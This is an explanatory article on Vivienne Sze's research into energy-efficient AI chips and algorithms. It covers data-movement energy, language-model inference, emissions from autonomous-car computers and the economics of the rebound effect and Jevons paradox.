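# Vivienne Sze on energy efficiency and the environmental footprint of AI

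## What Sze argues and where she has said it

Vivienne Sze is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who designs computing systems that use little energy. She mainly argues that engineers can cut the energy artificial intelligence uses by designing algorithms and hardware together, and that work on either one alone runs into limits. She has made this case in lectures, interviews and workshops over about a decade, applying it mostly to phones, robots and vehicles and much less often to the data centres behind chatbots.

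### From video compression to neural networks

Sze came to energy efficiency through video compression. As a doctoral student at MIT from 2006 to 2010, and then at Texas Instruments until 2013, she worked on compressing video without draining the battery of a portable device. In *The Intersection of SSCS and AI* (2020), a talk to circuit designers, she reviewed that work, including an early chip that decoded high-definition video on less than two milliwatts. The chip saved energy by running at a low voltage, at which each operation uses less energy but takes longer, and it made up for the lost speed by doing many operations in parallel.

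That method works only if the algorithm splits into parts that can run at the same time. Newer compression standards included a step called entropy coding, in which each piece of data depends heavily on the one before, and better circuits could not change that. Sze and her colleagues therefore changed the algorithm, and reported more than ten times the throughput with little loss of compression. She made the general point on a podcast from MIT's computer science laboratory, MIT CSAIL Alliances (2023), saying that hardware power can fall only so far "before you were limited by the software or the algorithm itself". She was also on the team that won a Primetime Engineering Emmy for developing the H.265 video standard.

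When Sze joined the MIT faculty in 2013, she moved from compressing images to having machines interpret them. Her stated goal was to make image interpretation as common as compression. The obstacle was complexity, because deep neural networks, the standard tool for interpreting images, were by her estimate more than a hundred times as complex as video compression.

A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. In a network that recognises cars, the early layers respond to edges, later layers respond to larger features, and the last layers identify the vehicle. Sze told students in a January 2020 lecture, *Efficient Computing for Deep Learning, Robotics, and AI*, that multiplying and adding make up over 90 percent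 of the computation. Training sets the weights from example data. Inference is each later use of the finished model, such as labelling one photograph or answering one question.

An accelerator is a chip specialised for one class of computation, here the arithmetic of neural networks. Co-design means designing the network and the chip together so that each suits the other. Most of Sze's results concern energy per task, the energy used by one defined task, such as a single inference. Total energy is energy per task multiplied by the number of times the task runs. She drew the same distinction on the podcast, saying that the size of the problem depends on how much computation a task needs and how many devices perform it.

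### From a task to its emissions

Sze's fullest statement on climate is a July 2020 talk, *Reducing the Carbon Emissions of ML Computing*. She gave it at Microsoft's online conference *Frontiers in Machine Learning 2020*, in a session on the climate impact of machine learning (ML). She began with the growing demand for computation. OpenAI had found that the computation used to train leading systems grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Meanwhile, transistors had stopped delivering the steady efficiency gains that once offset such growth.

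She then traced a chain from the job to the emissions. Someone wants a task done, and the task sets the demand for computing. A model turns that demand into a workload, meaning a particular set of calculations. Hardware carries out the workload and uses energy in doing so. The building adds more energy for cooling and for converting power. Finally, the source of the electricity determines how much carbon dioxide each kilowatt-hour releases. The later links multiply together:

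emissions = computing energy × power usage effectiveness × carbon intensity

Power usage effectiveness is the ratio of all the energy a data centre draws to the energy that reaches its computers, so 1.0 would be perfect. Carbon intensity is the weight of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour. Because the terms multiply, reducing one reduces the final result in the same proportion, provided the others stay the same. Sze sorted the possible savings under three questions: how, where and what to compute.

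She spent most of the talk on the first. For hardware, she recommended specialised chips that move data less, since fetching a number from memory can use far more energy than calculating with it. She also pointed to two less mature options, computing inside the memory itself and computing with light. For algorithms, she criticised researchers' common practice of judging a network's efficiency by counting its weights or multiplications. Neither count tracks energy use well, because neither includes all the data moved to and from memory. She advised making energy use a direct criterion in network design. One of her group's methods trims a network by starting with the layers that use the most energy. Another, NetAdapt, built with Google researchers, measures candidate versions on the actual phone and keeps adapting the network until it meets a set limit on energy or time.

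Sze wants networks and hardware designed together because a network that is efficient on one kind of hardware can be a poor choice on another. Her example is computing in memory. Designers of efficient networks usually try to reduce the number of weights, but a chip that computes in memory keeps the weights in place in large arrays, so a network with few weights may leave much of the chip idle. Such a chip may do better with fewer layers and larger filters (the blocks of weights that a network slides across an image), which runs against the trend in network design.

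Sze advised running experiments at places and times with cleaner electricity, because carbon intensity differs between regions and the share of renewable power changes over the day. She said power usage effectiveness typically ranges from 2.0 at worst to 1.1 at best. Moving a job from the worst end of that range to the best would cut its electricity use by 45 percent without changing the model or the chip. At a site already at 1.1, further improvements in power usage effectiveness could cut electricity use by only about 9 percent.

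The last question, what to compute, concerns demand, which Sze broke down into the number of requests, the amount of data and the quality of result that the user requires. Researchers could cut requests by making models easier to tune, since tuning means running the same training many times with different settings, and by publishing reproducible work, which spares others repeated attempts to replicate it. They could cut data by building in prior knowledge so that models learn from fewer examples. And they could weigh quality against emissions by asking, "Is the accuracy improvement worth the carbon emissions?"

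That last recommendation goes furthest, because it allows that some computations should not be run at all. But she gave no threshold or method for applying it, and her examples of avoidable requests came from research practice. Her slides listed no measure aimed at the number of queries customers send to a finished product, and they left out the emissions from manufacturing chips, which she addressed later.

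She closed by recommending practices, most of which she thought the field could adopt right away. Software should make energy-saving settings the default, or at least easy to choose. Researchers should measure and report energy and emissions in a standard form, which requires tools in both hardware and software.

### Phones, ChatGPT and data centres

Nine months later, in an April 2021 Q&A with MIT News, Sze explained the need for low-power AI by comparing a self-driving car with a smartphone. Processing the car's sensor and camera data can take about 2,500 watts, while the phone can use about one watt for computing. Both heat and the battery limit the phone. In her January 2020 lecture, Sze noted that a handheld device becomes too hot above roughly one watt, and that the embedded computers then used for such work drew more than ten. She told MIT News that closing the gap means rethinking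 every layer of the system. She did not mention emissions in the interview.

Sze returned to the subject on the 2023 podcast, when the host asked about the environmental impact and financial cost of AI. Her answer included her most direct remarks about a generative system, one that produces text or images on request. She said that ChatGPT's model had hundreds of billions of weights and had cost millions of dollars to train, much of it for electricity, though she gave no breakdown to support the electricity share. She added that inference might use even more energy than training because people run the model so many times, and gave a figure of millions of dollars a month for inference, which she called speculation. Her reasoning is stronger than her numbers. Training happens once for each version of a model, while inference happens with every use, so the owner of a popular service has a strong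 reason to make each answer cheaper.

On the podcast, Sze also discussed the carbon released in making a chip, which engineers call embodied carbon, as opposed to the operational carbon from running it. She connected this to an old problem in her field. A highly specialised chip is efficient but may not suit the next generation of networks, in which case owners replace it sooner. A more flexible chip is somewhat less efficient but may stay useful for longer. The problem matters more for cars, because people keep them for many more years than they keep phones.

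In November 2024 she took the same position at a workshop on data centres. The proceedings, the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), record a short disagreement with William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA. Dally thought operational carbon deserved more attention because manufacturing is a small part of a processor's lifetime emissions. Sze replied that both operational and manufacturing emissions matter, because specialised hardware might need replacing more often. More frequent replacement could raise manufacturing's share, but she gave no figures showing that it has.

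Sze made familiar recommendations at the workshop: move less data, use fewer bits for each number, skip multiplications by zero, and choose smaller models where accuracy allows. In her broader closing remarks, she said that the research communities working on different parts of the system are isolated from one another and need a shared language if anyone is to optimise the whole. She also said that people should understand how to use AI selectively, when the job or the costs make it worthwhile. This last point extends her 2020 question about what to compute from researchers choosing experiments to anyone deciding whether a job needs AI. She has not developed the principle into a programme. The National Academies paraphrase it in one sentence, and her three slides for the panel do not include it.

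### Several motives, and a conflict between them

Sze has several reasons for wanting efficient AI, and they do not all require the same result. Battery life and heat determine whether a small device can run a neural network at all. Speed matters because a car on a motorway may not have time to send an image to a distant server and wait for the reply. Keeping medical or financial data on the device that collects it helps protect privacy. She also wants AI to be available to people who live where networks are weak and to the many who cannot afford racks of servers.

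Lower energy per task serves every one of these aims, whatever happens to total energy use. Emissions, however, fall only if total energy use falls or the electricity becomes cleaner, and wider access means more devices doing more tasks. If engineers cut the energy of a task to a tenth and people then run it ten times as often, total energy use stays the same, even though everyone with a phone has benefited.

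Sze wants AI to be used more widely. When the podcast host asked whether energy efficiency could make AI more ubiquitous, she answered "Certainly" and gave the example of battery-powered sensors spread across farmland. She had told MIT News that lower energy requirements would bring AI to tiny robots, smart homes and medical devices. She also told MIT CSAIL Alliances that companies buy efficient chips because their power supply is limited, and efficiency lets them "cram more compute for a given power envelope". A company that uses efficiency this way does more computation but uses the same amount of electricity.

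Schorow (2022) reported in *How can we reduce the carbon footprint of global computing?* that Sze warned at a 2022 workshop that people tend to use more of a technology once it becomes efficient. But when the podcast host asked what excited her about the years ahead, she named both wider access and lower emissions, and did not say which should take priority if they conflict.

### Generative AI and her statements since 2025

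Sze has said little about generative AI. She discusses ChatGPT for about a minute in a 28-minute podcast. At the 2024 workshop, the session's keynote dealt with large language models, but the only efficient network Sze named on her slides was MobileNet, which recognises images on phones. Emissions are also a small part of her public speaking. Her laboratory, the Energy-Efficient Multimedia Systems Group, lists about forty entries from 2014 to July 2024 in *Talks and Tutorials*, and only the July 2020 talk has "carbon" in its title. She does not estimate what generative AI consumes or forecast AI's total demand in any of these statements.

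Colleagues have linked her work to data centres more closely than she usually does. *The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI*, a set of slides by her fellow MIT professor Olivetti (2025), lists Sze among the researchers who could help with data centres' demand for computing. It cites a tool for modelling computing in memory that she made with her long-time collaborator Joel Emer. Olivetti, rather than Sze, connects this tool to generative AI. The tool lets designers of devices, circuits and whole chips test their choices in one model, which is a practical response to the isolation Sze complained of at the workshop.

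Sze's own recent talks have kept to her usual subjects. Penn Today's *Efficient Computing for AI and Robotics* (2025) announced an April 2025 lecture at the University of Pennsylvania on principles and tools for energy-conscious design. The abstract for a Toronto lecture that November, in IEEE's *Efficient Computing for AI and Robotics* (2025), started with the rising compute demands of AI and robotics, then covered neural networks, calculations on data that are mostly zeros, and autonomous navigation. It did not mention generative AI or emissions.

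In June 2026 she was the senior author of a paper on Gleanmer, a chip that builds three-dimensional maps for small robots on about six milliwatts, roughly the power of a single LED. According to Zewe (2026), in *New chip could help tiny robots traverse complex environments*, the algorithm represents obstacles and free space as smooth ellipsoids, each of which can replace many small cubes. It builds them in a single pass over each depth image, so the chip never has to store a whole image. Sze called the paper a key example of how co-design can "really push energy efficiency".

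## What measurements of chips and networks show

Sze's advice to move less data rests on a table of energy use that she has shown in talks for years. Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, published the figures in 2014. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers, a common computer format for fractions, takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading one 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory on the same chip and 640 from the large memory on a separate chip. Sze explains on her slides that this is because larger and more distant memories use more energy.

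Suppose a network uses one weight 100 times. A chip that fetches the weight from off-chip memory every time uses 100 × (640 + 3.7), or about 64,400 picojoules. A chip that fetches it once and then rereads it from the small memory uses 640 + 100 × (5 + 3.7), or about 1,500 picojoules. Both chips use 370 picojoules for arithmetic, so the roughly 43-fold reduction comes entirely from fetching the weight from off-chip memory less often.

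These figures describe chips from a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, several generations back, though Sze was still using them at the 2024 data-centre workshop. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists newer figures for NVIDIA's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that trains and runs large AI models. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) gives two for the A100's successor, the H100. The table converts them all to the energy used to handle one number, in picojoules.

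| | Horowitz, 32-bit | A100, 16-bit | H100, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and one addition | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Read from on-chip memory close to the arithmetic | 5 | 25 | not given |
| Read from off-chip memory | 640 | 210 | 187 |
| Off-chip read relative to the arithmetic | 139 times | 150 times | 180 times |

Fetching a weight from off-chip memory still takes well over a hundred times as much energy as using it once, but the gap between on-chip and off-chip reads has narrowed. The A100's on-chip memory is much larger than the 8-kilobyte memory in Horowitz's table, and a read from it takes about an eighth of the energy of an off-chip read, compared with less than a hundredth in the table. With the A100's figures, using a weight 100 times takes about 21,100 picojoules if it is fetched from off-chip memory each time, and 2,900 if it is fetched once and then read from on-chip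 memory, a sevenfold saving. In practice a GPU saves more, because it copies blocks of numbers into its arithmetic units and uses each copy in many multiplications.

### Designing chips and networks to move less data

Eyeriss, a chip that Sze developed with Joel Emer and others, spreads computation over a grid of small units, each with its own tiny memory. It runs convolutional networks, which interpret images. These networks can reuse a lot of data because they apply the same filter at many positions in an image and many filters to the same patch. By exploiting this, Eyeriss cut reads from its shared on-chip buffer 100-fold and reads from off-chip memory 1,400-fold. Sze reports that it used less than a tenth of the energy of a mobile GPU overall. That saving reflects the chip's specialisation as a whole, not just data reuse, because a mobile GPU is programmable and does other work too.

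Sze's group estimated that computation takes 10 percent of the energy used by GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. Moving the weights takes 22 percent, and the other 68 percent goes to feature maps, the grids of intermediate values that each layer passes to the next. These shares come from a model that tracks memory accesses and assigns them energy values based on hardware measurements, so they are less direct than measurements of the network's energy use.

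The breakdown quantifies Sze's criticism of counting weights or multiplications. Moving the feature maps, which a count of weights leaves out, takes three times as much energy as moving the weights. Two layers with the same number of multiplications can also differ widely in how often they access memory.

Operation counts are also a poor guide to energy use on GPUs. Karfakis and colleagues report that an operation in the A100's general-purpose vector units takes 18 times the energy of one in its matrix units. They also found that when a language model handles only a few requests at once, the matrix units pad their fixed-size blocks with zeros and perform up to 64 times as many operations as the model needs. Running time is not a reliable guide either, since runs that took about equally long differed in energy by a factor of up to 6.6.

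Yang, Chen and Sze (2016), in *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks using Energy-Aware Pruning*, used energy estimates to decide what to prune, or cut, from a network. The usual way to prune a network is to remove its smallest weights. Their method starts with the layers that use the most energy and removes the weights in each layer that together affect the layer's output least. On AlexNet, it reduced energy use by a factor of 3.7 compared with the original network, at similar accuracy, while pruning by weight size reduced it by a factor of 2.1.

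GoogLeNet, which has far fewer weights to begin with, improved by a factor of only 1.6. The researchers also tried reducing the number of kinds of object that AlexNet had to recognise. The model could then be made much smaller, but the energy saving was limited, as expected if weights account for only part of the energy use.

Zewe reported that the 2026 Gleanmer mapping chip uses 6 milliwatts, roughly 2.5 percent of what the best existing chip for building maps would need. *Gleanmer*, the technical paper by Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the underlying figures as at most 5.7 milliwatts on average for the chip and 251 for an earlier accelerator called OMU, a 44-fold difference. That comparison uses Gleanmer's power when answering queries about a map but OMU's power when building one. Gleanmer averages 4.5 milliwatts when building a map, so the like-for-like difference is about 56-fold.

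But the two chips run different mapping algorithms, so part of the gap comes from software. *GMMap* (2023), which describes Gleanmer's algorithm, reported at least 69 percent less energy use than other mapping methods in tests on ordinary processors. According to a footnote in the Gleanmer paper, the chip's input-output circuits and clock generator draw another 38 milliwatts during map building and 85 during queries, which would bring the total to roughly 43 to 91 milliwatts. Fu and colleagues do not specify whether OMU's figure includes such circuits, so the ratio could be much smaller if the whole chips were compared.

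NVIDIA's Jetson TX2, a small general-purpose computer, is a fairer comparison for the hardware. It used at least 341 times as much power as the Gleanmer chip when running the same basic algorithm. The cleanest evidence for co-design comes from a change within Gleanmer. A robot planning a path checks many neighbouring points, and the chip can search its map once for 16 of them instead of 16 times. This cut the energy used by queries by 74 to 81 percent.

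### Fewer bits and more zeros

Reducing precision, the number of bits used for each number, saves energy on both arithmetic and data movement. In Horowitz's table, an 8-bit multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules and a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1, about 15 times as much. Going from 32 bits to 8 reduces the amount of data moved only fourfold, so data movement can account for a larger share of the energy used, even though the total falls.

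NVIDIA has used this method heavily. Dally told the 2024 workshop that the efficiency gains in AI chips over the previous decade had come from better number formats, which went from 32 bits to as few as 4, rather than from smaller transistors. His slides, which the National Academies published, describe a test chip that reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule with 4-bit numbers. That is about 0.01 picojoules per operation, although the chip was tiny and ran at low voltage, and half its input values were zeros.

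Engineers call those zeros sparsity. A chip can skip multiplying by a zero and doesn't have to store or fetch it. But it has to keep track of where the other values are, which takes energy and special circuits. In 2024 Dally thought that most of the savings from number formats had already been made and that the next savings would come from sparsity, though he wanted more research on hardware for it. By 2026 he saw room for formats beyond today's 4-bit systems, according to a National University of Singapore (NUS) report on a talk there. Sze warned at the workshop that both methods can reduce accuracy and often save nothing without hardware support.

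### Language models and the disagreement with Dally

Most of this evidence concerns image networks and robots, and large language models behave differently. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey* that the weights of ResNet-50, a typical image network, take up about 100 megabytes, while those of GPT-3 take up about 350 gigabytes. GPT-3's weights are far too large to keep on a chip.

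A language model works in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt at once, so each weight it fetches serves many tokens (words or pieces of words). Then it writes its answer one token at a time and fetches its weights again for every token. While writing, it also reads from a key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that grows with the text.

When a language model generates text for a single user, it gets almost no reuse from the weights it fetches. The chip reads each weight from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition per token. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that fetching the weights of a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2.24 joules per token with the low-power memory common in phones and laptops. At the A100's energy per operation, the arithmetic would take about 0.01 joules per token.

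Data centres save much of this energy by batching, which means advancing many users' answers together so that one fetch of a weight serves them all. By the figures in the table, an A100 has to share each fetch among about 150 tokens, and an H100 among about 180, before fetching the weights uses no more energy than the arithmetic. But limits on response time restrict batch size, and users can't share fetches of the key-value caches in the same way, because each user's text has its own.

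Sze and Dally appeared to disagree at the 2024 workshop. According to the National Academies, Sze said that AI uses much more energy to move data than to compute. Dally said that most of the energy demand came from computation because communication had become more efficient. Sze's evidence was the 2014 table, and the proceedings contain no breakdown from Dally.

Sze and Dally were probably counting different things. Sze's figures cover every memory access, including those within a chip. Dally was answering a question about training and had just described communication between GPUs in a cluster. If that was the communication he meant, he would have counted a GPU's reads from its own memory as computation. He also named tighter packaging of chips as a way to reduce the energy that data movement uses.

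More recent work supports Dally for some jobs. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the energy of a large matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B200 GPU. Data movement accounted for 17.9 percent, and reads from off-chip memory alone were only 3.8 percent. The remaining 82 percent includes power that the chip draws constantly as well as arithmetic. The matrices had 8,192 rows and columns, so each number was used in 8,192 multiplications, the kind of reuse that Eyeriss was designed to increase. Large matrix multiplications account for most of the energy in training and in reading prompts.

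The phase in which a model writes its answer looks more like Sze's case. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that this phase used most of the energy of inference and that memory access limited its speed. This does not prove that memory used most of the energy, because a GPU also uses power while it waits for data. Direct measurements rarely show how much energy memory used. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), for instance, attributes over 60 percent of a server's energy to its GPUs but does not separate arithmetic from memory inside the GPU.

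Estimates can fill that gap, but they depend on their assumptions. Vartziotis and colleagues concluded that computation takes most of the energy for a request with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, at most of the model sizes they considered. However, they assumed six operations per weight for each token, which is the usual figure for training, while inference needs about two. They then inferred memory traffic partly from the measured energy left after subtracting computation, so overcounting operations would also make them underestimate memory traffic.

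Sze's claim is therefore most likely to hold for a model answering a few users at a time, and least likely for training and long prompts. For a busy chatbot, whether it holds depends on batch size and text length. Her method generalizes better than her percentages. Google's data-centre accelerator, the TPU, passes numbers through a grid of 256 by 256 arithmetic units and uses each fetched number more than 100 times. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, credits this design with cutting the energy overhead of each computation more than tenfold compared with ordinary processors.

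Some evidence also supports designing hardware and software together at this scale. Karfakis and colleagues used a model that predicted the energy use of real A100s to within about 7 percent on average, and tested the effect of doubling the GPU's memory, memory speed or arithmetic speed one at a time. No upgrade saved more than 6 percent if the operator kept the old settings. When the researchers also searched for new ways to divide and batch the work, savings reached 31 percent. For writing answers, faster arithmetic saved more energy than faster memory because it allowed larger batches within the same response time, so each fetch from memory served more requests.

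### The cost of specialisation

Sze's workshop slides show the trade-off between flexibility and efficiency as a scale from general-purpose processors to chips built for a single application. At the specialized extreme, engineers could build a model's weights into the circuits. Sze said that designers often prefer not to, because models differ so much in their weights and structure. Tamar Eilam of IBM described a less extreme design, a chip with no external memory, which works well for smaller models. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) reports that adding on-chip memory shortens delays but significantly raises the energy that a chip uses regardless of its activity.

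A chip can sometimes handle different jobs with little loss of performance. Karfakis and colleagues simulated 726 GPU designs with memory stacked directly on the chip. The fastest design for generating answers within a fixed power limit had no shared on-chip cache, while the fastest for training kept a quarter of the A100's. Some compromise designs came within 5 percent of the best result on both jobs. The simulation covered only one language model, but it suggests that a data-centre chip can stay fairly general without falling as far behind specialised designs as a mobile GPU fell behind Eyeriss.

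Early replacement is harder to assess. Sze gave it to Dally as the reason for counting embodied as well as operational carbon, but Dally advised retiring outdated chips, arguing that the latest are the most efficient.

A hypothetical example shows how their disagreement depends on the source of electricity. Suppose that making any chip emits 5 units of carbon, and that a flexible chip emits 10 units a year in use and lasts six years, for a total of 65. A specialised chip uses 20 percent less energy but lasts only three years, so the owner needs two, for a total of 58. If the electricity becomes ten times cleaner and manufacturing stays the same, the flexible chip emits less, with a total of 11 compared with 14.8 for the specialised chips. Sze's concern therefore matters more where electricity is clean, and more for phones, which are often idle, than for GPUs that run day and night.

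### Energy per task at a fixed power limit

All of these tests measure energy per task, not how many times people will run the task. During large matrix multiplications, NVIDIA's B200 GPU runs at its power limit of 1,000 watts. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that used 5.6 percent less energy per multiplication than the best version in NVIDIA's library. The GPU still drew about 1,000 watts but ran about 5 percent faster, so the operator saves electricity only if the GPU then stands idle instead of starting another job.

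## What happens when use grows faster than efficiency

In March 2022, Sze moderated a panel at an online MIT workshop on computing and climate. Speakers described many ways to save energy, and the MIT materials scientist Bilge Yildiz said the goal was to make computing more than a million times as efficient. Schorow quotes Sze as warning that "once things are very efficient, people use more of it", which Sze said might increase the overall carbon footprint.

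For that to happen, use has to grow by a larger factor than energy per task falls. Sze didn't estimate how likely that was.

### Computers in self-driving cars

Later that year she published a study of a technology whose use could grow enormously. Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, estimated the emissions from the computers that fully autonomous cars would carry. Their model is a single multiplication:

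annual emissions = vehicles × computer power × hours driven per day × 365 × carbon intensity

Each car needs a lot of computing because it has to interpret images from many cameras continuously. A car running ten neural networks on each of ten cameras, 60 times a second, would make 21.6 million inferences in an hour of driving. A billion such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would make 21.6 quadrillion inferences a day, compared with the trillions a day that Facebook's data centres made at the time.

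If each of a billion cars drives for an hour a day with an 840-watt computer, the computers use 1 billion × 0.84 kilowatts × 365 hours, or about 307 billion kilowatt-hours (307 terawatt-hours) a year. At roughly the world's average carbon intensity, generating that electricity would emit about 140 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, which was the researchers' figure for all data centres' emissions in 2018.

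The cars and data centres match in emissions but not in electricity. Sze told MIT CSAIL Alliances that the cars would use a comparable amount of energy to data centres, but the paper puts data centres at 205 terawatt-hours in 2018, a third less than the fleet's 307. The paper's figures imply that data centres emitted about 680 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 460 for the cars. The cars would use as much electricity as data centres if each drew about 560 watts. Data centres have also grown since 2018, so the claim that the fleet would equal all of them is out of date. The estimate of 307 terawatt-hours for the fleet doesn't depend on that comparison.

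No such fleet exists, so the researchers gave each main input a range of values and ran a million random combinations. They centred driving time on 0.79 hours a day, the American average, and let it vary by about 40 percent either way, since people might travel more if they can do other things while riding, or less if they share cars. Companies keep their driving software secret, so the researchers built a stand-in from published neural networks, measured its power use and running time on a graphics card, and scaled the result to a more efficient NVIDIA computer made for cars.

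In the main simulation, 95 percent of the world's 1.2 billion vehicles were autonomous and had the smallest workload the researchers considered, an average of eight cameras and ten tasks. The fleet's average emissions were about twice those of data centres in 2018. Larger workloads, averaging up to 16 cameras and 100 tasks, were very likely to push emissions above 1 percent of the 2019 world total.

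The researchers also calculated how much power each computer could draw before the fleet's emissions matched those of data centres. In 90 percent of scenarios this limit was below 1.2 kilowatts, so computers drawing that much would exceed it in most scenarios. MIT News' *Computers that power self-driving cars* gave the share as "over 90 percent" and wrongly presented 1.2 kilowatts as the limit that would keep emissions in check. By the study's formula, 1.2 kilowatts is low enough only if cars drive for about 36 minutes a day or less. At the average driving time the limit is about 900 watts, and a fleet of 1.2-kilowatt computers would emit about a third more than data centres did in 2018.

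### How fast efficiency would have to improve

Sudhakar and colleagues then projected emissions from 2025 to 2050. In one scenario, autonomous cars reach 95 percent of the market by 2050, the computing each car does doubles every three years, and electricity gets cleaner by 1.5 percent a year. Hardware efficiency would then have to double every 1.1 years or faster to keep 2050 emissions within the level data centres produced in 2018.

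The researchers estimated that efficiency currently doubles every 2.8 years. They fitted a line through the specifications of ten car computers, some of them only announced, and the line explains about half of the variation between them. The estimate also relies on operations per second per watt, which they acknowledge is an incomplete measure of efficiency.

Even so, the gap is too wide for a better estimate to close. Doubling every 2.8 years multiplies efficiency by about 490 over 25 years, while doubling every 1.1 years multiplies it by about seven million. The efficiency of computing as a whole doubled about every 1.6 years until 2009, which would also be too slow. Cleaner electricity would not be enough by itself either. At the current rate of hardware improvement, emissions exceeded the data-centre level even when the researchers assumed that carbon intensity would fall by 12.9 percent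 a year, a pace consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 degrees.

At the current rate, efficiency would improve slightly faster than the assumed workload grows, so each new car's computer would need slightly less power than the last. Much of the growth in emissions therefore comes from the number of autonomous cars, which starts close to zero.

The model leaves out the energy that cameras and other sensors use, the emissions from making the computers and sensors, and the computing needed to develop and train the software, all of which would raise the total. But the assumption that workloads keep doubling may be too pessimistic, because carmakers already have a reason to save energy. As Sze acknowledged on the podcast, a computer that uses a lot of power shortens an electric car's range.

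Some of the savings that Sze recommended in 2020 are unsafe in cars. A data centre can postpone a job until renewable power is available, and a phone can run a smaller, less accurate network, but a moving car cannot safely do either. The researchers therefore hope for specialised hardware and for algorithms that need less energy without losing accuracy.

### Which growth counts as rebound

The study shows how growing use can outweigh better efficiency, but it doesn't measure the effect Sze warned about. The number of cars and the efficiency of their computers are separate inputs, so in the model, more efficient computers never lead anyone to buy a car or drive further.

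*The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2014) defines the rebound effect as the percentage of an expected energy saving that is lost because consumers and markets respond to an efficiency improvement. It includes only the growth in use that the improvement causes. If that growth wipes out more than the whole saving, total energy use rises, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox.

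The car fleet can illustrate the difference. Suppose it grows from one billion cars to three billion regardless of chip efficiency. With 840-watt computers, its energy use would rise from 307 terawatt-hours to 920. If engineers halve the power of each computer, the fleet uses 460 instead. Total use has still risen by half, but there is no rebound, because the better chips delivered all the expected savings. If the lower running cost also leads people to drive 10 percent more, the fleet uses 506 terawatt-hours. The extra driving cancels 46 of the expected 460 terawatt-hours in savings, a rebound of 10 percent.

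Real statistics rarely show what would have happened without the better chips. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that data centres' workload grew by 340 percent while their energy use grew by 20 to 70 percent, so energy per unit of work fell by about 61 to 73 percent. These figures don't show how much of the extra work was caused by efficiency. If it would all have come anyway, there was no rebound and efficiency prevented most of the growth in energy use, but if efficiency caused all of it, the rebound was over 100 percent.

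The same problem affects a popular argument about language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023 and that spending on large language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this an example of the Jevons paradox. But competition can also lower prices, and companies may be spending more because the models have become more capable. Spending is a poor measure of energy use, too.

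### Jevons's argument about coal

The paradox is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient engines and furnaces would make Britain's coal run out sooner. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts investment. Iron gets cheaper and people buy more of it, until the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Cheaper iron also helps other industries expand, and they burn coal too.

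Jevons applied this argument to industry but not to household fires. His main example was the steam engine, which by his estimate had become at least ten times as efficient in less than a century, as its use spread through mines and factories. This history makes his argument plausible, but British industry was also growing for other reasons, so we can't tell from the history alone how much of the extra coal use came from efficiency.

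Sudhakar and colleagues mention the paradox once, when discussing safety. They suggest that if engineers halve the time a network takes to run, carmakers may run it twice as often. Assuming each run also takes half the energy, total energy use stays the same, which is a rebound of exactly 100 percent.

### How demand determines the total

The size of the rebound depends on how much more people use something when its price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. In *The Rebound Effect*, Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006) explain how this elasticity relates to energy use. In the simplest case, the price of a task falls in proportion to the energy it needs, and the elasticity stays constant.

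Suppose efficiency improves by a factor e. The energy and the price of each task both fall to 1/e of what they were. Use grows by a factor of e^ε. Total energy is use multiplied by energy per task, so it changes by a factor of

e^ε × 1/e = e^(ε − 1)

The table shows what happens when efficiency improves tenfold.

| Elasticity (ε) | Use, compared with before | Total energy, compared with before | Share of expected saving lost |
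|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 15.8 times | 158% | 165% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, people run about three times as many tasks, but total energy use still falls by about two-thirds. The paradox occurs when elasticity is above 1. At 1.2, for example, total energy use rises by 58 percent.

For very small improvements, the share of the saving lost is about equal to the elasticity, so economists often use one to estimate the other, but this doesn't work for large improvements. An elasticity of 0.5 means losing about half of the saving from a very small improvement, but only 24 percent of the saving from a tenfold one.

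Economists define rebound as any extra use that efficiency causes, and most rebounds cancel only part of the saving. Some recent writing on AI doesn't clearly distinguish rebound from the paradox. *Expert Assessment* (2025) treats the two terms as synonyms, and *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) lists elastic demand, which normally means an elasticity above 1, as a condition for any direct rebound.

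For familiar uses of energy, the paradox appears to be rare. Gillingham and colleagues selected the more reliable studies of driving, petrol and household electricity in rich countries, and found elasticities generally between 0.05 and 0.4. These imply that rebound cancels 5 to 40 percent of the expected saving, and 5 to 25 percent in most of the studies. They found little support for backfire.

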